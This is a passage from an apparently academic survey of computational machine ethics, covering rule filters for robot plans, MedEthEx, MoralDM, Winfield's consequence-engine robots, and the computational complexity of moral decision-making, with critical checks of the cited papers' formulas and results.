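The Asimovian rule is named after the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the two dilemmas, the rule forbids both acting and doing nothing, so the robot has no permissible plan.

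Pushing the man fails the principle of double effect partly because the model scores pushing as bad in itself. The model also uses a single fact, "dead on track", to represent both the man's death and his blocking of the trolley, which makes his death a means of stopping it. In the boat case, the model represents the man's death separately from his leaving the ship, so the death is only a side effect. Many people would see the two cases as very similar ways of using someone's body weight.

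To find out whether a harm is a means, the program deletes occurrences of the harm from the plan and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. It has to try different subsets of these occurrences, and twenty occurrences have more than a million subsets. For example, if a robot lights a room with a lamp and a candle, an object stays visible when either light is deleted, so the program must delete both to show that the light mattered. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses changes nothing, so the program must delete just one to show that the pressing mattered.

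Judging a plan by its final state also has a moral flaw, because it allows a robot to injure someone as long as it heals the injury before the plan ends. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel note that a modeller can prevent this by adding a fact that becomes permanently true when the harm occurs.

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) treat each rule as a filter that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones. In their example, a robot in a burning office building can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in any order. Employees get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the fire does more damage to the building the longer it burns.

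When only injuries count, the utilitarian filter returns the five plans that begin with evacuation. If saving the building is also rewarded, the filter also accepts two plans that fight the fire first, even though people get hurt. The robot avoids this if it applies safety first and considers saving the building only when choosing among the remaining plans. This leaves two plans, both of which evacuate the employees before putting out the fire.

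Limarga and colleagues also test a rule permitting any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start. They call it hedonism, though it has nothing to do with pleasure. Nobody is injured at the start, so no plan can improve on that, and the rule permits none.

The filters based on harm can also reject every plan. If injuries and fire damage count equally, "no new harm" permits only the five plans that evacuate first, and "remove harm" permits only the five that put out the fire first. A rule that combines the two permits nothing, because no plan avoids both harms. Limarga and colleagues prove that the utilitarian filter always returns at least one plan if there are any to choose from, since some plan is always the least bad. This helps a robot that has to act, but the filter gives no warning when every plan is terrible.

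All five of their rules give the same verdict on two plans that end in the same state, but the principle of double effect can give different ones. If Mr Smith exercised because of honest encouragement and happened to misunderstand something the robot said, he would end up healthy and mistaken, as he does after the lie, but the robot would have done nothing the principle forbids.

### A utilitarian rescue agent

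Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle that may abandon its orders on moral grounds. The vehicle moves around a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones, and can carry two victims at a time. Its user assigns it one victim to rescue. Each victim must be picked up within 45 time units. The utilitarian design makes a detour for another victim within five cells if doing so raises this score:

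U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

In the paper's illustration, the vehicle sets out to rescue John and notices Sheila nearby. The utilitarian agent picks up Sheila and misses John's deadline. A "dutiful" agent first checks whether it could still save John after the detour. It couldn't, so it goes to John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

The researchers ran each design on the same 1,000 random maps. In one version of the test, entering a hazard broke a rule but took no extra time.

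| Design | Makes detours for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects its assigned rescue | Completed assigned rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

In the other version, each step into a hazard took five extra time units. The amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6 per cent, below the deontic agent's 81.3 per cent, because short cuts through hazards now used up the victim's time. The utilitarian agent completed the fewest assigned rescues of all five designs and took the longest.

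The utilitarian agent tested by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compares the present with the moment after it has picked up the new victim, rather than comparing whole plans. If Sheila is four safe cells away, the detour scores 50 − 4 = 46, so the agent goes. John's death would subtract 100, but the calculation leaves it out because it comes later. Over the whole mission, saving Sheila instead of John gains nothing, since one of them lives and one dies either way. An agent that maximised the final total would have no reason to swap them, yet the researchers conclude that the results show the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning.

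The number of victims rescued supports this reading. With no time penalty, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which lacks only the check on the assigned rescue. Because the check increased the number of people rescued, a utilitarian who looked further ahead would have had a reason to keep it.

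## Several duties and protected values in place of one total

The dutiful rescue vehicle combined a score with a separate check. MedEthEx and MoralDM rely even less on a single total, though both still take numbers as input. MedEthEx never adds its scores for different duties together, and MoralDM sets its totals aside when a choice involves a value that people refuse to trade.

### Ross's duties and a patient who refuses treatment

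After JEREMY, its builders turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who held that we have several moral duties and that none of them is absolute. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to go, but not if that means driving past an injured cyclist. Ross listed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself. According to *Health Care Ethics*, a textbook chapter, most ethicists rely on several principles in this way.

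Ross's list splits the utilitarian principle into two duties, beneficence and nonmaleficence. Anderson and colleagues welcome the split, because treating the avoidance of harm as the stronger duty explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. They object that Ross gave no method for settling conflicts between duties, apart from consulting one's intuition. People could then justify whatever they wanted by declaring the convenient duty the most important. They argue that without a decision procedure, the theory can fail all four criteria they had applied to JEREMY.

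MedEthEx (2006) supplies a procedure for one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommended. Should the worker accept the refusal, or try again to change the patient's mind? The program considers three duties and scores each action on each of them:

- Nonmaleficence runs from −2, if the action will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
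- Beneficence runs from −2, if the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly, to +2, if this action will do so.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A decision is fully autonomous only if it meets three conditions. The patient must understand the situation and the likely consequences of refusing. The choice must not result from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and it must not result from an internal constraint, such as pain, medication or irrational fear. The program asks the user questions about the patient and converts the answers into scores.

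Preventable harm can be absent, moderate or severe. The possible improvement in quality of life can be absent, moderate or large. The decision is either fully autonomous or not. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

### From four cases to a principle

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases. They took the right answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the ethicist on their own team.

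In the first case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. The worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. In the second, a patient refuses a drug because of false rumours about it. This decision is not fully autonomous, but the worker should still accept it because the drug would only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus.

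In the third case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. In the fourth, a patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face. The growth has damaged his career and social life, and his doctor believes he is refusing because he is depressed. In both cases, the worker should try again.

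For each case, the program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's scores. In the first case, accepting scores −2 for nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −4.

| Case | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
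| 4. Surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

These four rows are positive examples, in which the first action is better than the second. Swapping the actions reverses every sign and gives four negative examples. MedEthEx then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each rule, or clause, sets minimum differences between the two actions. The program starts from a positive example and lowers the minimums as far as it can without covering a negative example.

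In the chemotherapy case, for example, the differences are (2, 2, −2). The clause must exclude the reversed virus case, whose differences are (0, 2, −2), and a minimum of 1 for nonmaleficence does this. The program can then drop the requirement for beneficence, because doing so admits no other negative example.

The finished principle has four clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences in its favour satisfy any of them:

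1. Autonomy is at least 3.
2. Nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
3. Nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
4. Beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or give up a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the worker should accept the decision. A nurse could apply the rule without any numbers, since it depends only on which category the patient falls into. Nobody has to decide whether "severe" harm is exactly twice as bad as "some" harm.

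The recommendation depends heavily on how the user judges the patient's autonomy. If a user regarded the first patient's religious beliefs as an irrational fear, the same program would recommend trying again.

### Why a weighted sum failed

Anderson and colleagues rejected giving each duty a weight and adding up the weighted differences, because they considered linear weights not expressive enough to capture how the duties relate to one another. The training cases support this, since no positive weights fit both the antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b, so a must be more than 1.33(n + b). The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a, so a must be less than n + b.

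But the failure comes partly from the scoring. The program gives 2 for accepting a fully autonomous decision and 1 for accepting a less autonomous one, a small difference for a distinction that overrides everything else. If the top score were 10 instead of 2, weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would reproduce the program's verdict in all 18 cases. In the antibiotic case, the weighted sum would be −16 − 8 + 33 = 9 in favour of accepting.

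So a single total could work here if somebody chose suitable codes, but only because harm and benefit have fixed limits. If harm could grow without limit, enough of it would outweigh a score of 10, whereas the first clause would still protect the patient's decision.

The authors also used clauses because they didn't know in advance what form the relationships between duties would take, and because they wanted rules that people could read and a computer could check for contradictions.

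### What four cases out of 18 can support

The four training cases were enough to produce a verdict in each of the other 14, which Anderson and colleagues present as support for their method. Most of these verdicts need very little learning. If a worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal even when it will probably lead to death, then the worker should also respect one that will do less damage. This reasoning settles the other eight cases with a fully autonomous decision. The remaining nine cases look like this:

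| Decision not fully autonomous | No gain in quality of life | Some gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preventable harm | Accept | Accept (training case 2) | Try again (training case 4) |
| Some preventable harm | Try again | Try again (training case 3) | Try again |
| Severe preventable harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Four of the six untrained verdicts in the table follow in the same way, because the reasons for the recommended action are at least as strong as in a training case. The other two depend on the learning program's guess. In these cases, the treatment would prevent some harm or severe harm but wouldn't improve the patient's quality of life, and the program recommends trying again because no example so far rules it out.

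The guess matters because Anderson and colleagues say the learned principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. The direct comparison is between a patient who would avoid some harm but gain nothing and one who would gain something but avoid no harm. The program tries again to persuade the first patient but accepts the second patient's refusal. An ethicist supplied the verdict for the second patient, but the verdict for the first is one of the two guesses.

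Another principle fits the training cases just as well. It adds 1 for some harm or some gain and 2 for severe harm or a large gain, and calls for trying again with a patient who isn't fully autonomous if the total is at least 2. This treats the two duties as equally strong. It differs from the learned principle only when there is some preventable harm and no gain, so an ethicist's opinion on that case would have been more informative than opinions on most of the others.

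The clauses are also less reliable outside the 18 cases. Suppose a patient is equally willing to have either of two treatments. One would prevent severe harm and the other would greatly improve the patient's quality of life. The differences in favour of the first treatment are (4, −4, 0), which satisfies the third clause. Those in favour of the second are (−4, 4, 0), which satisfies the fourth. Under the principle, each treatment is therefore preferable to the other, which violates its designers' criterion of consistency. The designers expected to refine the principle as new cases came up, and their later program GenEth extends the approach to other dilemmas.

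MedEthEx remained an early prototype. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later medical adviser that starts from similar principles but represents them with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of causal links between facts about a case.

### MoralDM and the values people won't trade

Unlike MedEthEx, which was designed to give the right answer, MoralDM, a program built at Northwestern University, was designed to give the answer that people give. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM as a model of human judgement in cases where adding up utilities does not correctly predict what people choose.

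Many of these cases involve protected values, which *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) defines as values that people think should not be traded off. Ritov and Baron found that people who hold such a value show more omission bias, a tendency to object more to harmful actions than to harmful failures to act. In one scenario, a convoy of food trucks is heading to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it.

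MoralDM's user enters such a story in simplified English, and the program translates it into logic with the user's help. It draws on 1.2 million facts about everyday things, along with a list of protected values that its builders entered. It then adds up the utility of each option and applies one of three rules:

- If no protected value is involved, it picks the option with the higher utility.
- If a protected value is involved and the two utilities are roughly the same size, it picks the option that doesn't violate the value.
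- If a protected value is involved but the utilities are of different orders of magnitude, it again picks the option with the higher utility.

The first rule is the program's utilitarian mode. The other two belong to its deontological mode, named after theories on which some actions are wrong whatever their consequences. Only the second rule can choose the option with the lower utility. Dehghani's doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), includes the code for the second rule, which selects the option of doing nothing.

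A second part of the program reasons by analogy. It compares the new story with stories it has already solved, looking mainly for a similar structure of causes and choices, and picks the decision supported by the largest number of good matches. If the rules and the analogies lead to different decisions, the program normally follows the rules.

### The famine convoy and the parameter k

For the convoy, the program counts each life saved as +1 and each death as −1. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900. Doing nothing scores −900, since 1,000 people die and 100 live. The program then has to decide whether these two utilities are roughly the same size. It treats A and B as close if

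|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

The number k lies between 0 and 1, and a larger k makes the program overlook larger differences. With k at 0.2, for example, 900 and 1,000 are close, because the gap of 100 is less than 200. With k at 0.05 they aren't, because the gap is more than 50. The program sets k in two steps:

k = 1 − |a / b|

ε = k / (1 − k) if k is below ½, and (1 − k) / k otherwise

Here a and b are the two utilities. If a protected value is at stake, the program adds ε to k and becomes less sensitive to quantity. If not, it subtracts ε and becomes more sensitive.

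In the paper's example, a and b are 900 and −900, so k starts at 0. Then ε, which is 1, raises k to 1 because human life is a protected value. According to the paper, the utilities are now close, so the program leaves the convoy alone.

The printed formulas don't give this result. With k at 0, ε is 0 / 1 = 0, not 1, so the protected value has no effect. Raising k to 1 wouldn't help either, because the gap between 900 and −900 is 1,800, and k = 1 allows a gap of at most 900. By the printed test, the utilities are far apart whatever the value of k, so under the third rule the convoy would go to the larger camp.

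One companion paper, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), gives the fullest account of k but repeats the problem, with the same formulas and example. Another, *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), prints no formula for k and refers readers to that account. The dissertation also repeats the example, but the program rules in its appendix suggest an explanation. They calculate k from the numbers of lives lost and saved by a single option, here 100 and 1,000, rather than from the total utilities of the two options. The formulas work if both numbers are treated as positive.

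| | As stated in the example | Printed formulas with 900 and −900 | Printed formulas with 100 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of k | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| k with a protected value | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Verdict with a protected value | Close | Far apart | Close |
| k without one | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Verdict without one | Far apart | Far apart | Far apart |

The last column gives the intended results, although 1.01 is slightly above the permitted maximum for k. But the starting value of k is the gap divided by the larger number, here 900 / 1,000, which puts any two numbers exactly on the border between "close" and "far apart". Adding even a tiny ε then makes them close, and subtracting it makes them far apart.

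If diverting the convoy would save a million people and kill one, the program would still classify the two numbers as close and do nothing. The appendix also lets the causal structure of a story lower k by ε, but this only cancels the increase and puts the numbers back on the border, which counts as close. On this reading, the third rule never applies, and quantity has no effect on the program's choice when a protected value is involved.

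People with protected values can still be sensitive to consequences. Ritov and Baron found that they had only a weak tendency to be unconcerned about numbers. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin tested 74 students on the convoy and two environmental scenarios. Some students said whether they would act and gave the largest loss they would accept. Among them, those with protected values accepted smaller losses, as MoralDM assumes. The other students said yes or no to a series of possible losses, from 10 to 90 per cent of the loss from doing nothing. In this group, those with protected values accepted larger losses, so they were more sensitive to the consequences. The differences for the convoy were not statistically reliable, because nearly everyone held human life to be a protected value.

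Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether one should act at all, while the second implies that some trade is expected. They compare this to selling an heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price but, once they decide to sell, may feel that respect for the heirloom demands the best possible price. To model both results, MoralDM would need to account for the question's format as well as the values at stake.

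### How the program performed

Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice that participants had made in the original experiments.

| Test | Scenarios | Rules alone | Analogy alone | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

MoralDM's perfect score on the first test shows that it can depart from utilitarianism, but not that it does so in the right cases. In every scenario, participants had chosen the option with the lower utility, so a program that always picked that option would also have scored 8 out of 8. A program that always did nothing probably would have too, since the printed rules can reach such an answer only by choosing inaction. A better test would mix in other cases, including some in which people hold a protected value and still choose the option with the higher utility.

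The second test used all 12 scenarios from one of Ritov and Baron's experiments, four of which were also in the first test. The language system couldn't translate eight of the 12, so the researchers encoded those by hand. They had introduced the language system partly to avoid hand encoding, because people can shape the encodings, even unintentionally, to produce the right answer.

Analogy helped most in this test. The rules failed in four scenarios. In one, about Israeli settlements, they failed because the program had no information that the land was a protected value for Israelis. In three of the four, the program found the answer by comparing the scenario with other stories, such as one about a nature reserve.

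A third test measured how analogy improves with experience. The researchers formed every possible library of one to seven scenarios from the first eight, 254 in all, and used each library to solve the scenarios it didn't contain. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Blass and Forbus, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, later explored having the program reason from generalisations, because comparing a new case with every stored one becomes impractical.

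The dissertation shows two more ways in which the tests were not fully independent. Dehghani set the similarity required for a good analogy by trying several values on four scenarios drawn from the test set and keeping the best. The list of protected values also closely follows the test scenarios, including the extinction of fish, the felling of forests and the dismissal of factory workers.

### Correcting the calculation or copying the answers

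Dehghani tested MoralDM more fairly by putting four of the scenarios to 270 people in Iran. Of those who held human life to be a protected value, 79 per cent diverted the convoy, the opposite of what MoralDM predicted. Many of them said that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. Dehghani then added a rule that allows a sacrifice if the culture regards it as moral, and the program matched the majority in all four scenarios. Dehghani argues that this isn't utilitarian reasoning, because these people still regarded the lives as protected. But the new rule selects the option with the higher utility, so in the convoy case it gives the same answer as a utilitarian would.

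Other research also casts doubt on inaction as a general default. In *Protected Values*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with protected values about the environment tended to prefer action, and felt obliged to act more often than they felt forbidden to. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* argues that protected values rarely forbid inaction, because a duty never to let something happen could create endless obligations. That argument would support MoralDM's default.

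Judged as psychology, MoralDM should leave the convoy alone if most people would. But its agreement with the majority isn't evidence that the majority is right, and the papers encourage that reading by calling matching decisions correct and, in one place, "the correct moral one". A utilitarian would object that participants who refused to divert the convoy let 900 more people die than necessary. MoralDM's results can't rebut that objection, because its builders put the refusal into the rules.

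MedEthEx has a better claim to be correcting the calculation, since it is meant to find out which action is right. The paper describes its method as a version of reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's procedure of moving back and forth between principles and judgements about cases. Either can be revised in Rawls's procedure, so a good principle may persuade someone that a firm intuition was mistaken, but in MedEthEx only the principle can change. If an ethicist disagrees with a verdict, the program adds the case to its examples and learns new clauses.

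The program can therefore make ethicists' views more consistent and extend them to cases they haven't considered, but it can't show that they were wrong about the cases they started with. A utilitarian who agrees with *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* would say that using ethicists' exceptions to utilitarianism as training data assumes the point in dispute. Anderson and colleagues could reply that a settled judgement about a dying patient's right to refuse an antibiotic is more secure than any general theory that conflicts with it.

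## Predicting consequences and the cost of computing them

JEREMY, MedEthEx and MoralDM rely on their users to supply the consequences of each option. A robot acting alone has no such user, so it must predict the consequences of its actions itself.

### A robot that simulates its next move

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that represents the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. The engine runs in a loop:

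1. It reads everyone's current position and direction of movement.
2. It takes one of the robot's possible next actions and simulates what would happen to the robot and to the others.
3. It scores the danger to each of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision might score 4.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other action, and then passes the scores to a rule that selects one.

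In the paper's example, a human is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it selects "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the human to keep her out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule resembles Asimov's first law, but they do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

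The rule puts the human first instead of adding up the dangers. A sum would give the same answer here, since the collision totals 8 and standing still totals 10. But if the collision scored 6 for each party, it would total 12, and a program that minimised the sum would let the human fall.

The printed rule also has a gap. Suppose the human is standing still, well away from the hole, and only "ahead right" would endanger her. She is then not equally safe under every action, so the rule accepts any of the other three, including the one that takes the robot into the hole. The version the team tested avoided this by penalising such actions separately.

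### One endangered robot, then two

The researchers tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H couldn't detect the hole, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

On its own, A reached its goal in every run without falling into the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then carried on to its goal, again in every run.

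In a third trial, two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A saved one robot in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs, although it had enough time to save one in the other 14 too.

Winfield says that the robot, A, "dithers". A would set off towards one robot, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time, because its engine started afresh every half second with no record of which rescue it had begun. Its successes depended on small accidents of timing that made one robot appear to be in danger first.

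The team could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but decided that this was a job for ethicists rather than engineers. Without a rule, A saved 22 robots in the 33 runs. It would probably have saved at least 33 if it had picked one at random each time and kept going. A random choice favours neither robot, so it is hard to see what moral objection an ethicist would have to it. A reader commenting on Winfield's post quoted a novel in which Asimov's robots choose at random in this situation.

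The experiment also made prediction easier than it would be elsewhere. Cameras tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulator, and the researchers had programmed the layout of the arena in advance. The engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed. This was slightly wrong, but frequent updates corrected the error. A person who might stop, turn round or jump over the hole would be harder to predict.

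*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes a second version for humanoid robots that tests a sample of the possible actions instead of a full grid. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that this version assigns a large negative utility to any breach of Asimov's laws, and the largest to harming humans. It also warns that a small coding error could reverse the robot's priorities.

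Mathematical checking can catch some of these mistakes. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies it to the consequence engine. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this meant replacing the scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. This kind of check can show that the program chooses correctly among the outcomes it predicts, but not that the predictions are true.

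### How the work grows

The engine had half a second for each round of simulation. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so it could simulate 300 seconds in that time, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have left time for only 15 actions.

Planning a second move would take much longer. If 30 second moves can follow each of 30 first moves, the engine has to simulate 300 + 9,000 = 9,300 seconds, which takes 15.5 seconds. After 10.5 seconds of one run with two endangered robots, A had already missed its chance to save either. Planning three moves ahead would take almost eight minutes.

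Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers count basic steps instead of seconds, because a faster computer takes less time per step but still has to carry out the same number of steps. They usually call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n or n², and intractable if no such method exists.

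*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to show how combinations can make a choice harder to compute. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good by itself takes one check per ingredient. But ingredients can taste good separately and horrible together, so finding the best salad may mean considering every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

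Some problems are undecidable, which is worse than intractable, because no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop.

### Which consequentialist problems are tractable

Stenseke begins with an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly reports the moral value of any action or plan. This removes the difficulty of prediction, leaving only the search for the best option. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes about n steps. If each action has several kinds of value that add up, such as pleasure and fairness, the work is n times the number of kinds, which is still tractable.

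Choosing a plan can be harder than choosing a single action, because actions can be combined and ordered in many ways. Suppose a robot in a burning building can wake the residents, open the doors, call the fire brigade and fight the fire, each at most once. It has 4 plans with one action. Any of the other 3 actions can come second, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 plans with two actions. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three actions and another 24 with all four, making 64 in total. If the order didn't matter, there would be only 15.

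| Possible actions | Up to two actions, in order | Any number, ignoring order | Any number, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Even with an oracle that could predict the results of a million plans a second, checking every ordered plan for 20 actions would take about 210,000 years. Limiting plans to two actions keeps the problem tractable. The problem is hard because actions can affect one another, as when opening a door feeds a fire. If they didn't, the robot could judge each action separately and carry out all those with a positive value.

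Without the oracle, the robot also has to work out what causes what. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. In Stenseke's example of a runaway trolley, a public holiday affects how many operators are on duty, staffing and rain affect their stress, and staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway. Calculating the probability of the last event is tractable if the causes form a simple chain. For networks in general, it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Approximating the answer is just as hard in general.

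The problem is even harder when information is incomplete and the world changes. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unattended children may get into mischief. If what each child might do can change while nobody is watching, even finding a roughly optimal way to divide the babysitters' attention is intractable. When an agent can observe only part of its situation and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

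Applying rules can take much less computation than calculating utility. Stenseke cites a result about the tests that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel apply to whole plans. The work of checking a plan for actions that are bad in themselves grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, whereas their utilitarian test belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be intractable.

Most of the results on causal networks assume that problems in NP do not all have efficient solutions, which mathematicians widely believe but have not proved. The count of plans doesn't need this assumption. If a machine can't infer anything about the value of one plan from the value of another, it has to check every plan to be sure of finding the best. Stenseke mostly studies how hard it is to find the exact best answer in the worst case, so a particular problem may be much easier, especially if it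 is small or has a structure that a program can exploit. For example, the robot with four possible actions needs to check only 64 plans.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The results support this if "perfect" means always finding the best option, but they don't rule out a machine that usually finds a good one.

### More people or deeper consequences

If a machine can't calculate everything, somebody has to decide what it should leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this as a choice between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups that the machine represents separately plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is the number of time steps over which it follows the consequences. Their simplified cost model is

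cost = αb + βbHᵖ

The first term is the computation needed to represent everyone, and the second is the computation needed to simulate what happens to them. The constants α and β are positive, and p is at least 1. If the total computation is fixed, increasing the breadth reduces the possible depth.

Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 1,000. If 20 patients don't affect one another, the breadth is 20 and the machine can look 49 steps ahead. If all 20 affect one another, there are 190 connections and the breadth is 210, so it can look only 3 steps ahead.

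The model underestimates the computation needed because it leaves out the search among plans. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that the number of plans can grow exponentially with depth.

They represent act utilitarianism with this formula:

value of a plan = Σ γᵗ U(s(t)), from t = 0 to H

Here s(t) is everyone's situation at time t, and U is the total welfare in it, summed over all the people and their relationships. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later welfare counts for less. If γ is 0.9, welfare ten steps ahead has about 35 per cent of its full weight. Discounting resembles Bentham's propinquity, which JEREMY left out, but many utilitarians would object that a pain is just as bad next year as today. The discount has a mathematical purpose, since without it the total over an endless future might be infinite.

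According to Kanwal and colleagues, a utilitarian uses the available computation for as much breadth as possible and accepts moderate depth. This works well when people have little effect on one another, as with the separate patients, but requires more computation when they interact strongly.

They describe other moral theories, in what they call caricatures, as different ways of allocating limited computation. Rule-based ethics reduces the computation needed by excluding forbidden plans before any comparison. Contractualism, which is based on whether anyone affected has a strong objection, involves predicting what happens to a few people over many steps and judging a plan by how the worst-off of them fares. Virtue ethics involves no prediction and relies on habits learned earlier.

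Their worked example shows how too little depth can reverse a verdict. A moderator on an online platform can sanction either two extremists or those two and a "connector" who links them to two moderates. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads through the network. The values are negative because they measure polarisation and disagreement.

| Steps ahead | Sanction nobody | Sanction extremists | Sanction extremists and connector |
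|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector and misses the resentment that spreads later. Its choice is worse than the best one by about 0.32, a shortfall called regret. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the program treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, it has to sanction all of them or none, however far ahead it looks. Representing them as two groups makes the best option available again. The numbers are illustrative, so the example is not evidence of how real moderation works.

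The framework explains how two people with the same values can disagree, for example because one looks further ahead. It explains less convincingly why moral theories disagree. Suppose one plan gives two people welfare of 10 and 0, and another gives each of them 4. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is 10 rather than 8, while the framework's contractualist prefers the second because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 0. Unlimited computing power wouldn't change either preference. Kanwal and colleagues say they don't argue for any particular theory, but they measure regret against total discounted welfare, so the contractualist's choice counts as an error of 2.

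### Looking back from each possible outcome

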